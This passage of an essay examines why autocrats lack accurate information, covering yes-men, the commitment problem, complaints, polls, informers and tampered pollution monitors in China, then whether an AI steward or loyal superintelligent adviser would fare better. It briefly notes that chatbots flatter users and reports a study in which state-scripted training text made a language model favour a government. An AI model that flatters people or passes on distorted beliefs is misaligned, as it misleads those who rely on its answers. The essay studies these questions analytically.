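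Other economists think better contracts can solve this. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a well-designed contract can get a worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. Häfner and Taylor (2022), in *On young Turks and yes men*, study an adviser who researches how much to invest in a project. She is tempted to exaggerate her findings when the project is expensive and to play them down when it is cheap. The employer can limit the damage by committing to ignore extreme recommendations about expensive projects and mild ones about cheap projects. These remedies work only if the adviser believes the employer will keep to the terms. A company's adviser can usually sue if the company doesn't, but a dictator's adviser has nobody to appeal to.

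Block (2001), in a reply to Prendergast, argued that companies run by yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, while governments face little or no such pressure. Rulers do eventually learn from a famine or a lost war, but only after the bad advice has caused harm.

### Why rulers choose worse advisers

A ruler also chooses his advisers. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (a vizier is a chief minister). As one of them summarized the argument in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), dictators generally prefer loyal but less competent subordinates, because able ones tend to notice the leader's weaknesses and change sides. Xenophon's Hiero similarly complains that tyrants fear brave, wise and just men and, after getting rid of such men, have only bad and slavish ones left to employ.

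A later paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), sets out the reasoning in detail. A ruler facing a challenger doesn't know whether he is vulnerable. He can choose a safe but burdensome policy or an easier, risky one. If he is vulnerable and chooses the risky policy, he loses power. His adviser receives a private signal of the danger, which is more likely to be right if the adviser is more competent. An adviser who sees danger can warn the ruler or tell him that all is well. If the adviser lies, the challenger rewards him if the ruler falls, but a ruler who survives punishes him.

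Suppose that the ruler is vulnerable one time in five, that an honest adviser earns 1, and that an adviser caught lying loses 4. If an adviser who is right 60 percent of the time sees signs of danger, there is only a 27 percent chance that the ruler is vulnerable, because real danger is rare and the adviser makes many mistakes. The challenger would have to offer this adviser more than about 14.3 to make lying worthwhile. For an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time, the same signs mean a 69 percent chance that the ruler is vulnerable, so any reward above about 3.2 is enough. The ruler can't see what the challenger has offered, but he can protect himself by hiring a less able adviser, who is loyal mainly because he doesn't know when betrayal would be worthwhile.

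How much competence a ruler gives up for loyalty depends on what he stands to lose. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler who has his opponents killed faces fewer challengers, but he also gains a reputation that makes his successor more likely to kill him. Because losing power is more dangerous for him, he puts more weight on loyalty and picks less competent advisers, which makes serious mistakes more likely. Egorov and Sonin call the result an "informational bubble". Dividing the job between two advisers helps, because each is less sure that a challenger would win and so is harder to bribe. The ruler can then appoint abler people, but he will still choose less able ones when the stakes are higher.

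Egorov and Sonin apply this to Vladimir Putin. They write that he gave high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, and that before invading Ukraine in 2022 he ignored experts who did not fully support the war. They say his inner circle failed to warn him of the likely consequences, as Nicholas II's had before he took Russia into the First World War, but they don't claim that Putin's advisers betrayed him.

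Such cases are suggestive, but Egorov and Sonin chose them because the decisions turned out badly. They acknowledge that some arguments made each decision look reasonable at the time, and that the United States, a democracy, badly underestimated the cost of invading Iraq in 2003. In the 2023 version of their paper, they predicted that the war in Ukraine would very probably bring down Putin's regime, but they left this prediction out of the 2026 version.

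Egorov and Sonin cite better evidence from studies that compare many autocracies and find that policy tends to get worse towards the end of a ruler's time in office. This fits their theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that long-serving rulers remove the people who could have stopped them. One exception is Francisco Franco, who brought in capable economic reformers in Spain in the late 1950s, about two decades into his rule. Egorov and Sonin note that he did so after a sharp fall in repression, as their theory would predict.

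In a blog post, *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes a model he is developing in which the threat to a ruler comes from his deputy. Rulers in the model usually prefer a moderately competent deputy, such as Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov. More capable rulers can risk having more capable deputies. Kemal Atatürk relied on İsmet İnönü, a gifted diplomat and strategist who succeeded him as president of Turkey, for most of his time in power. Gehlbach thinks such partnerships are rare, but the model suggests that a ruler's ignorance depends partly on his own ability as well as on how much people fear him.

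### The commitment problem

A ruler could get better information if he could credibly promise people that honesty would not hurt them. But once they have spoken, he has what he wanted from them, and he may then want to punish them or use what they said against them. People will therefore look for a commitment, meaning a promise about how information will be used that the ruler cannot break at will. A ruler whom nobody can restrain cannot give one, even if he intends to keep his word.

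In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson studies this difficulty in the case of pay. He imagines a leader who needs captains to fight for him and promises them a share of the revenue if they win. Once in power, the leader is tempted to keep the money. If he could cheat the captains without consequences, they would expect him to do it and nobody would fight for him.

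Myerson then supposes that a cheated captain stops fighting for the leader but that the other captains don't hear about it. The leader now has some reason to pay, since he will need captains against the next challenger. But a captain who has received all his money must still worry that the leader is secretly cheating others, which would leave a smaller army and a greater chance of defeat. Myerson proves that such a leader would always be better off if he could commit to keeping more captains than anyone will believe he intends to keep.

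His solution is a court where the captains regularly meet, which strengthens the leader by giving his supporters the means to remove him. If one captain complains or is unexpectedly missing, the rest know that something is wrong and can all withdraw their support. The leader then pays everyone, because he could lose his throne if he cheated even one captain.

Myerson's paper is about rewards for fighting, so applying it to honesty is an inference. A king who invites one adviser to speak freely in private can dismiss him the next day without anyone else learning why. If the whole council hears the advice and sees what happens to the adviser, the king has more to lose by punishing him. But a council that can protect an honest member can also plot against the king. If he keeps his advisers apart to prevent this, he gives up the arrangement that would have made his promise not to punish honesty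 believable.

Ordinary subjects rarely have even this much protection. A farmer who complains about a governor can't count on the army to desert if the governor takes revenge. Even if the ruler announces that complaints are welcome, the farmer has to consider whether anyone would stop or punish the governor, and whether the ruler would find out about the revenge at all.

### The ratchet effect

People can be worse off for being honest even if nobody wants to punish them for it. Soviet factory managers had reason to hide how much their plants could produce, because if a plant exceeded its target, planners would raise the target the following year. Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for this pattern, in which people who reveal what they can do face higher demands later.

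Suppose a village pays 100 sacks of grain a year in tax and could pay 120 without hardship. The ruler doesn't know this, so he offers a single payment worth 30 sacks to any village that reports its true capacity, and he promises not to raise its tax. If he keeps the promise, the village gains 30 sacks by being honest. But once he knows about the extra grain, he can raise the tax by 20 sacks a year, and after two years the village will have lost more than the 30 sacks it received. Villagers who expect this will keep reporting that 100 is all they can manage.

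The villagers may expect this even of a ruler who is neither greedy nor cruel. If the next district is hungry, a kind ruler has a good reason to take the extra 20 sacks, and the villagers can see that he will have such reasons again. A bigger reward could persuade them, but it would have to cover everything they expect to lose in later years. The ruler could instead fix the tax for ten years, but that would help only if someone could stop him from changing it. He would then have to leave the grain with the villagers even in a famine.

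## The view that rulers can find out what they need to know

A village that hides its spare grain from the ruler may still write to him when its bridge collapses, because it wants him to pay for a new one. Some political scientists think a ruler can learn most of what he needs to know from messages like this and other sources. Martin Dimitrov makes the fullest case for this view in *Dictatorship and Information* (2023). He spent about 15 years reading the files of communist parties, secret police and state news agencies.

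He starts from the observation that single-party communist regimes have lasted longer than any other kind of dictatorship. If their leaders had been guessing about discontent, coups and revolutions should have ended the regimes sooner. Their survival is weak evidence by itself, since a strong police force can keep an ignorant government in power, but the files show that some leaders were well informed. In 1983 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, predicted that opposition groups would multiply and take up environmental issues and human rights. Its reports from 1988 and 1989 confirm that they did. In the summer of 1989, Bulgaria's leader, Todor Zhivkov, knew about widespread unrest and about a plot against him in the Politburo, the party's top committee, but the plotters still removed him that November.

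Dimitrov accepts that rulers are sometimes uninformed. Workers' unrest surprised East Germany's leaders in 1953, and in 1999 China's security ministries did not expect some 10,000 followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement to gather outside the leadership compound in Beijing. He argues that regimes have to build ways of collecting information, and that this takes time. The first ones mostly help a regime punish its enemies after the fact, while later ones can reveal discontent early enough for the regime to give people some of what they want.

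On this view, the East European governments fell in 1989 because they couldn't act on what they knew. Their economies were too weak to pay for concessions, and too few people were still afraid for anything short of mass repression to work. Kuran could reply that a ruler who knows discontent is growing still can't tell whether it will erupt, as in his example of two societies of ten people. Hindsight may also make the Stasi forecast look more impressive than it was.

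Dimitrov distinguishes information that people volunteer to the regime, such as complaints, from information that the regime extracts from them, for example through surveillance. People may be trying to hide the second kind.

### Complaints and petitions

People in communist countries wrote to the authorities to ask for housing, jobs, unpaid wages and pensions. In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023), Dimitrov says that people making such requests "don't lie", so their complaints are free of preference falsification. He is probably right about what people want, since a family that pretends to like its cramped flat won't get a bigger one. But the family has a reason to lie about its circumstances, and might say that seven people share its two rooms when only five do. An official can visit and count them. Even if he doesn't, many letters about housing from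 one city are good evidence of a shortage there.

The number of complaints is informative too. It fell as the East European regimes approached collapse, although Dimitrov had expected it to rise. In another interview, CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023), he discusses a Bulgarian regional administrator who noticed that complaints had become rare and concluded that either the government had solved everyone's problems or people no longer trusted it. A ruler can't tell which from the letters alone. Protests help a ruler tell the difference because, according to Dimitrov, people who have given up on complaining are more likely to take to the streets.

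Complaints reveal much less about politics than about housing. People who criticize the party itself risk punishment, and even a complaint about a leaking roof can bring retaliation from the official responsible. Dimitrov says long-lived communist regimes learned to protect complainants because they preferred letters to protests. But the regimes never got much information from ethnic minorities, who sent few complaints and seldom became informers, and fell back on repression and forced assimilation. Matovski (2024) notes in *Martin K. Dimitrov. Dictatorship and Information*, a review of Dimitrov's book, that minorities were always the first to rebel.

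### Secret opinion polls

A poll can reach people who would never write a letter, and it can ask them about politics. They have some reason to answer honestly if they believe that nobody will trace their answers and that the results might change policy. Many evidently didn't believe this. A former employee of a Bulgarian research centre told Dimitrov that its polls showed 90 to 92 percent agreement with official policy. The staff told the leaders that this couldn't be true, which the leaders already knew.

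Officials learned to pay more attention to the few who expressed opposition, since hardly anyone would invent it. But the share of people who admit opposition is also hard to interpret. Suppose 40 percent of people are dissatisfied and one in five of them admits it, so the poll shows 8 percent. If the next poll shows 16 percent, the ruler should worry, but he can't tell whether the dissatisfied have doubled to 80 percent of the population or whether there are no more of them than before and two in five now dare to say so.

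Dimitrov finds that polls in the Soviet Union, East Germany, Bulgaria and Poland became more accurate in the 1980s as fear declined. This shows that an autocrat can learn from polls, but it also supports Wintrobe's claim that fear keeps him ignorant. Dimitrov distrusts Chinese polls in which 95 percent of people approve of the central government. He takes more interest in the gradual fall in approval of local governments, which may mean people are answering more openly.

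### Informers

An informer can hear what people say to their friends, which is often closer to their private preferences than what they tell a pollster. People speak freely because they don't know that anyone is reporting them. Once they suspect it, they speak more carefully, and the ruler has to work out which remarks were sincere. The informer may also exaggerate discontent, because he would lose his pay if he kept reporting that all was well.

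The East German, Soviet and Bulgarian security services recorded jokes about the regime, and one Bulgarian report covered people's dreams. Officials didn't know what to do with this material, because a man who tells a joke about the leader may only want to make his friends laugh. Dimitrov says Zhivkov asked that people not be prosecuted for such jokes. According to memoirs, which Dimitrov tends to distrust, Zhivkov also had his associates repeat the jokes to him and laughed at them.

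Surveillance is better at uncovering plans than attitudes. In April 2005 the Beijing police sent a text message to every mobile phone registered in the city, warning people not to join illegal demonstrations. Organizers had been using text messages to arrange an anti-Japanese protest for 1 May, and the protest didn't take place. Dimitrov believes the police had been reading the organizers' messages. But he also finds that China has had more secret police informants than East Germany did, and that it kept using them after installing surveillance cameras. In 2023 he explained that automated surveillance often didn't show whether someone intended to act against the state, so officials still needed people to interpret it.

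Informers can make a ruler less secure as well as better informed. In their survey of research on dictatorship, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) point out that a ruler who relies on his secret services has to share power and money with them. People other than the ruler may also read the services' reports. Matovski writes that the men who overthrew Zhivkov dared to act only after reading security reports about growing discontent.

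### Local elections

A central government can't inspect every village, but it can let villagers vote on who runs theirs. If the ballot is secret and the result counts, villagers have a good reason to vote honestly, since that is how they remove an official who steals. The government learns which local officials people dislike without sending anyone to ask.

However, the officials at risk of losing may choose the candidates or count the votes. Dimitrov reports much suspicion in China about the value of grassroots elections. Even a fair local election reveals little about support for the national leader, because villagers can vote for or against their headman, whatever they think of the party. Elections with a predetermined result still provide a little evidence of public opinion, such as where Bulgarians cast invalid votes in 1949, which Dimitrov studies.

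National elections reveal more but are riskier for the ruler. A semicompetitive election can deter challengers, as in the model of Gehlbach and colleagues, but everyone sees the result. Poland's communists allowed a partly competitive vote in June 1989. Solidarity won, and a coalition government took office that autumn. Dimitrov doubts that elections, permitted protests and the press are a regime's main sources of information, because they inform the ruler's subjects as well as the ruler. He thinks regimes use them mostly to appear responsive and depend on private reports to learn what people think.

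### Tolerated journalism

A ruler can learn from a newspaper that a governor's granary is empty. Journalists have some reason to report this accurately, since local readers can check it and a rival paper may correct them. But those readers also learn that the government is failing and that others are angry about it.

Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009), in *Why Resource-poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, argue that how much media freedom a ruler allows depends partly on oil. A ruler without oil needs a working economy, so he needs officials who do their jobs, and he can't reward or punish them properly unless someone independent reports on their work. An oil-rich ruler can censor the press, put up with bad officials and still stay in power. Egorov and Sonin's survey reports that more oil goes with less media freedom in dictatorships but not in democracies. One of the three economists writes in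 a Moscow Times column, *Profit Is Good*, that the evidence covers more than 100 countries over 15 years. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove that oil-poor rulers tolerate journalists in order to monitor officials, because oil money also pays for propaganda and police.

The models of protest (2013) and censorship (2014) by Peter Lorentzen, who studies Chinese politics, involve a similar trade-off. A ruler who lets workers march over unpaid wages, for example, finds out which factories are cheating them, but also shows workers elsewhere that marching is possible. It therefore makes sense for him to allow some protest and critical reporting, but to limit both when they might encourage a wider revolt.

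Communist governments also had their news agencies write confidential reports for leaders. In China, a restricted bulletin called *Neibu cankao* ("internal reference") carried news considered too sensitive for the public, including reports of hunger. It circulated during the famine that began in 1959 but evidently wasn't enough to prevent the disaster, whether because reporters held back or because leaders didn't act.

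### Rulers who depend on popularity

If polls become more accurate as fear declines, a ruler who hardly uses fear should be able to learn a lot from them. Guriev and Treisman think such rulers have become more common (*How Modern Dictators Survive*, 2015). They calculate that 22 percent of non-democracies were carrying out mass killings in 1975, but only 6 percent in 2012. Rulers such as Alberto Fujimori in Peru relied more on persuading people that they were competent.

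In Guriev and Treisman's model, a ruler is either competent or incompetent. He and a small elite know which, but ordinary citizens have to judge from their living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite says in independent media. They overthrow him if enough of them decide he is incompetent. To prevent this, he can pay for propaganda, bribe the elite, censor it or equip the police. All of these reduce living standards, so spending too much can reveal his incompetence. He generally uses force against the public only after the other methods have failed, and people can then tell that he is in trouble.

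The model describes what citizens know about the ruler, so any conclusion about what he himself knows is an inference. He can probably measure his popularity quite well, since people who believe he is competent have no reason to lie about it and his critics have less to fear. But he is measuring opinions that he has manipulated. In 2000 a tape appeared that seemed to implicate Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, in the killing of a journalist. It set off protests that led to the Orange Revolution four years later. Even if everyone had answered honestly, a poll taken just before the tape came out could have given him a poor idea of how long his support would last.

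Managing the news also deprives a ruler of some information. Fujimori's government paid television channels more than $36 million a year to slant their coverage, which must have made the channels less useful to him for finding out what his ministers were doing. Fear also may not decline as much as Guriev and Treisman suggest. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, describes a disagreement between researchers who think propaganda replaces repression and others who find that the two often rise together. If they do rise together, a ruler with high ratings still has to wonder how many people were afraid to give a different answer.

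### Pollution monitors in China

A government can collect some facts without relying on people to report them. China's local officials used to measure air pollution and send the figures to the central government, which judged the officials on those figures. They could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. From about 2012, the government connected monitoring stations to a system that sent readings to Beijing in real time and raised an alert if those from neighbouring stations were inconsistent.

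*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the change to measure how much officials had been hiding. It compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city's switch, mainly for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across). The stations kept the same PM10 equipment, and a new reporting system would not suddenly make the air dirtier, so a jump in readings on that date would point to earlier dishonesty.

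Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average after automation, and the increase lasted. Satellite measurements showed no jump. Officials had been reporting roughly 65 micrograms for every 100 they should have. Because officials might have chosen a convenient date to hide the change, Greenstone and colleagues also looked only at cities that automated on the government's deadline, and found a larger rise of 57 micrograms. Of the 74 cities they examined separately, 33 showed a statistically significant increase. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) gives the average increase across cities as 28.2 micrograms.

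Officials lied most where it helped them. Underreporting was greater in poorer and more polluted cities. It was also much greater for PM10, which nearly always determined a city's official pollution score, than for nitrogen dioxide, whose readings rose by only 6 percent. Sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

The monitors could replace dishonest officials because they measured particles in the air directly, but they can't measure preferences. A sensor shows how much dust a family breathes, but not whether they would give up a factory's jobs for cleaner air. Online searches for face masks tripled after automation, which suggests that people cared about pollution. But the government publicized the problem at the same time, so Greenstone and colleagues couldn't tell what had prompted the searches. The searches also couldn't show what people would sacrifice to have fewer factories.

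### How officials can close the channels

Those who think rulers remain uninformed can accept that all of these channels sometimes work. They object that people use a channel honestly only while it is safe, and that the officials it exposes often decide whether it is. A governor named in a complaint may control the office that opens the mail, appoint the election committee, and have the local editor arrested. Officials do suppress complaints. Egorov and Sonin write that dictators end up in an "informational vacuum" almost as a rule. One of their examples is Hosni Mubarak, who had governed Egypt for decades and seemed unaware of his unpopularity the day before he lost power.

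Officials may be able to corrupt even a physical instrument. In 2016 China's government took about 1,500 pollution monitoring stations away from local governments and hired six private firms to run them. Fisman, Wang and Ye found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) that local governments then began buying more services from the firm assigned to their city. After they signed these contracts, pollution readings on the ground fell while satellite readings stayed the same. The researchers estimate that collusion cancelled 65 to 130 percent of the reform's benefits in the affected cities.

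In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a set of conference slides on the paper, Yang (2026) questions whether all of this was cheating. A city could have moved polluting businesses a few kilometres away from its monitors, which would lower the readings without changing a satellite image that averages over a wider area. It might also have hired the firm because the firm was already there. Yang adds that bribing a firm with real contracts costs more than altering a number, so the reform may have helped even if some cities got around it. In the city of Linfen, people did tamper with the monitors, blocking their air inlets and spraying water on the sensors, which cut readings by 30 to 50 percent. The authorities detained 16 people, and the former head of the environmental bureau went to prison for two years.

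Defenders of this view can point out that the ruler found out about Linfen, and that a ruler with several sources can check them against each other. Cross-checking works well for pollution because a mayor who sprays water on a sensor can't tamper with the satellite. It works less well for loyalty, since a person who is afraid to complain will probably also be afraid to tell a pollster the truth or vote against the governor. Complaints, polls and votes may then all suggest that the governor is popular, and the ruler may take their agreement as proof.

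## Two views of an AI steward's access to the truth

A ruler who checks complaints against polls and sensor readings is attempting something the philosopher John Stuart Mill thought almost beyond a human being. In chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill objected to the common saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He argued that this would take "not merely a good monarch, but an all-seeing one". The king would need correct and detailed information about every branch of the administration in every district, and would have only 24 hours a day to supervise it all. Otherwise he would have to find many honest and able people to do the work, and a few trustworthy enough to supervise the others. Mill thought the job so demanding that a good despot would hardly agree to do it.

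A king who gave one minute to each of a million subjects would need almost two years without sleep. An AI steward might avoid this limit by running many copies of itself to read every letter, ledger and court record as it arrived. But Mill also required the information to be correct, and people could still lie in the letters the steward reads. Some researchers' arguments suggest that a steward would be misled much as human rulers are, because it would learn from people who have reasons to hide what they think. The opposing view is that people hide what they think because of features of human rule that a steward's rule would lack.

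### Learning from a frightened population

The pessimistic arguments come from research on human autocrats who use AI. The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI can distort an autocrat's decisions. They were answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, as Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. Harari had suggested in 2018 that machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in many examples, could turn the autocrat's habit of gathering all information in one place into an advantage. The three replied that officials adjust any figure that affects their careers, and that a program learning from adjusted figures will reproduce the adjustments.

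They also expected such programs to make existing errors worse. Suppose a governor's reports wrongly describe one district as disloyal, and a program trained on them leads the ruler to send more police there. The extra police record more offences, and the program is retrained on those records, so the district looks more disloyal every year. In a democracy, people there could complain publicly that the program was biased, but in an autocracy few would dare. Meanwhile, the program's output appears to confirm what the ruler already believed. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes the three researchers' warning that AI can undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies".

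Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims", because it had no data to test them. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* tests a similar argument, which Yang developed independently. A program that censors social media learns from posts people have already written. Where criticism is dangerous, people write less of it, so the program has few examples of it to learn from. Yang claims that more repression leaves less useful information in the data, and that AI therefore performs worse.

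Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and a Chinese social media company's model for scoring how politically sensitive posts are. He found that automated censorship became less accurate as repression increased, and that its accuracy fell further during political crises. According to an earlier abstract of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy falls in a crisis because people reveal their true preferences. A program trained on years of cautious posts suddenly has to classify angry ones.

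More data of the same kind hardly helped. By Farrell's account, the program became significantly more accurate when it also learned from Chinese-language posts on Twitter, which the Chinese government couldn't delete. Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, is more doubtful about this remedy in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*. He points out that people on Chinese platforms use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear abroad, and he cites studies in which foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. Both could be right, since foreign posts could improve a program much and still leave it worse than one trained on uncensored posts written in China.

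The study measured how well a program does a censor's job, not how well it finds out what people want. A post can be easy to recognize as forbidden and still reveal little about how many people agree with it. Censorship programs are also much narrower than an AI steward would be. Law writes that AI can't censor ideas it has never read, but a present-day language model can often work out a new pun because it has read many others. The most relevant finding for a steward is probably that extra data from the same frightened people added so little. A steward that collected a hundred times as many guarded statements might learn little more.

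### What an AI has already absorbed

A steward might begin with mistaken beliefs even if nobody had lied to it. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and governments influence what appears there. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, notes that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so Chinese training text has to come largely from an internet that the government controls. Baidu Baike, a government-backed online encyclopedia, had over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China bans.

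Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced how this affects what models write. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping, China's leader. They looked for documents that shared long passages with these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers use for training. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so filtering out official websites would miss most of them.

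They tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving extra training to Llama 2, a model whose internal settings researchers can alter. After it was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. A version trained on other news from state-controlled media called China a hybrid, and the version trained on the scripted articles answered no, citing the "people's democracy".

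The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models in this way, but they found a similar pattern in those models' answers. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered political questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this last result is a correlation and that each of their findings could have other explanations. For example, people writing in a country's language may like its government more than foreigners do.

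The danger for a steward is that a model can learn a population's public preferences and treat them as private ones. But the study also shows that outsiders can detect some of the distortion. Waight and colleagues did this by comparing languages and matching texts to known scripts, and a superintelligent AI could presumably do the same on a larger scale. It would have more trouble detecting distortion in sentences that people wrote cautiously on their own, because it would have no script to match them to.

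### The arithmetic of finding opponents

An autocrat who uses AI to identify opponents would have another problem even if his subjects were honest. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call it the calibration dilemma. The AI estimates how dangerous each person is, and the ruler must set a cutoff above which the police act. Lowering the cutoff catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, whose treatment creates new grievances. Raising it spares more innocent people but lets more opponents escape, so he has to choose which mistake to make more often.

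The dilemma is severe because real opponents are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a population in which one person in ten thousand is a genuine threat. In a million people there would be 100 real opponents and 999,900 others. A test that is 99 percent accurate for both groups would flag 99 of the opponents and 9,999 of the others. The police would receive a list of about 10,100 names, and anyone on it would have roughly a 1 percent chance of being an opponent.

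Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true for a given level of accuracy, but a more capable system might be more accurate:

| Accuracy of the test | Opponents flagged | Other people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | about 100 | 50% |
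| 99.999% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |

The list becomes reliable only when the test's error rate falls well below the share of opponents in the population. A ruler could also run a second test on the 10,100 people flagged by the first. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would leave about 98 opponents and 100 others. In practice the two tests would often make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag an innocent man because he travels at night.

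Their other reasons for doubting that better AI will help apply even if the error rate falls below 1 percent. Citizens learn which words, routes and friendships attract attention, and they change their habits, so the system is always learning from behaviour they have already given up. Officials report too many threats to look vigilant, or too few to make their district look stable. Pooling may also limit how accurate any system can be, since no test can pick out opponents who behave exactly like loyal citizens.

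Anastasopoulos and Lian take much of their evidence from China during the Covid pandemic, when a Health Code system gave each person a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they could travel or leave home. The system put some healthy people into quarantine with no workable way to appeal. Protests spread in November 2022, and the government announced a sweeping relaxation of restrictions on 7 December. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a sudden switch from an overly strict cutoff to a looser one. The example fits their argument only loosely, because the system was screening for infection and the government was also under economic strain. It still shows how quickly false alarms can become a political problem when a system covers a whole country.

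### What a steward would need to find out

A steward that wanted to know whether people would like a new railway would need to know what most of them prefer, not which individuals oppose it. Wrong guesses about individuals matter much less for that purpose. Suppose 600,000 of a million people want the railway, and the steward guesses each person's view correctly 99 percent of the time. It would count 594,000 supporters correctly and mistake 4,000 opponents for supporters, for a total of 59.8 percent instead of 60. Even at 90 percent accuracy it would get 58 percent, and if it knew its error rate it could calculate the true figure.

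Mistakes nearly cancel here because they go in both directions and neither group is rare. When people falsify their preferences, the mistakes mostly go one way. Suppose everyone knows the steward is fond of railways, and half of the 400,000 opponents pretend to want this one. Support then appears to be 80 percent. The steward would see the same figure if 800,000 people really wanted the railway and nobody pretended, or if only 200,000 wanted it and three in four opponents pretended. Asking everyone instead of a sample wouldn't help the steward tell which was true. The calibration dilemma therefore has little effect on averages, but the problem Yang studied distorts them.

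A steward would sometimes need to find rare individuals too. Some would want to be found, such as a family whose child has an unusual disease, and they could say so. Others would hide, such as a manager who sells their hospital's medicines. If one manager in ten thousand did this, a 99 percent accurate test would again produce about a hundred false alarms for each thief. False alarms do so much damage in the cases Anastasopoulos and Lian describe partly because of how the police respond to them. A steward could instead respond by counting the medicines, which would harm an honest manager much less than an arrest would.

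Their article also describes how a reputation for seeing everything can reduce what a ruler learns. Governments and technology companies exaggerate what surveillance can do, so people censor themselves even where no one is watching, and the resulting calm looks like contentment. An AI steward might well deserve such a reputation, and it wouldn't have to threaten anyone to acquire it. People who believed the steward could see everything, but were unsure what it would do with the knowledge, might be just as careful.

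### A secure ruler with a truthful adviser

The case for optimism begins with the harm rulers have done through ignorance. In 1959 the Communist Party chief of Ryazan, a region southeast of Moscow, promised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to triple the region's meat deliveries in one year. Officials met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding animals and by buying meat from other regions. Production then collapsed, and the party chief killed himself. Khrushchev didn't want to ruin Ryazan's farms, but he had rewarded a promise he couldn't check, and everyone who could have warned him had reason to keep quiet.

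Some writers on AI safety argue that a human ruler with absolute and secure power, served by a loyal superintelligence, would escape this kind of ignorance. They are mainly concerned with whether he would treat people well. Their argument has one part about security and another about information.

Past rulers had to worry about losing power and often their lives. Fear of rivals gave them practical reasons to be cruel, to extract money from their subjects and to distrust anyone capable. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not have these reasons. He also wouldn't need his subjects' labour, since machines could do the work, and he could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself. On this view, most people have some goodwill towards others, and a ruler this secure would gradually act on it more.

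The ruler gets his information from the AI adviser. Human courtiers flatter him because he controls their careers, but a loyal AI has no career to protect and would tell him the truth whenever he asked. Present-day chatbots often flatter their users. The reply is that a superintelligence must distinguish truth from wishful thinking to plan and invent so well, so it would be unlikely to flatter anyone by accident. The ruler would have to order it to soften its answers, and he would remember doing so.

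This ruler could still remain ignorant if he avoided asking questions whose answers he would dislike, or preferred the company of human admirers. Supporters of the argument accept these risks, and think a few truly cruel people would remain cruel however safe they were. They explain why the adviser would tell the ruler what it knows, but mostly assume that it knows what his subjects think. A farmer who fears the ruler has no more reason to confide in the ruler's AI than in his police. Even an honest adviser that hears only cautious answers can pass on nothing better, although it could warn the ruler that they were cautious.

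### Replacing the ruler with a steward

The argument changes if the AI governs instead of advising. There is then no human ruler who can refuse to ask it for the truth or prefer to listen to his admirers. A steward has good intentions by definition, so they no longer depend on how power affects a person. The claim that a steward would be well informed still needs support, which has to come from comparing it with human rulers.

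A steward with no rivals would have less need for the information that human rulers find hardest to get. Wintrobe's dictator doesn't know who would desert him for a challenger. If no challenger could succeed, a steward could be wrong about who was loyal and still govern well, provided it knew what people wanted and what was happening to them. It would also have no reason to prefer incompetent helpers to able ones who might betray it, as rulers do in Egorov and Sonin's model. But people would have no way to remove a steward that proved worse than they had hoped, and they would know this when deciding how frankly to speak.

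The steward would also have no reason to punish people for their opinions. A human ruler punishes critics because criticism can spread and bring him down, or because it wounds his pride. If the steward had neither motive and people knew it, Havel's greengrocer could take down his poster without fear of the government, though he might still worry about his neighbours. He would also need reason to believe the steward meant well, which is the problem of commitment again. And a household could still exaggerate its needs to get more help, even if it didn't fear the steward.

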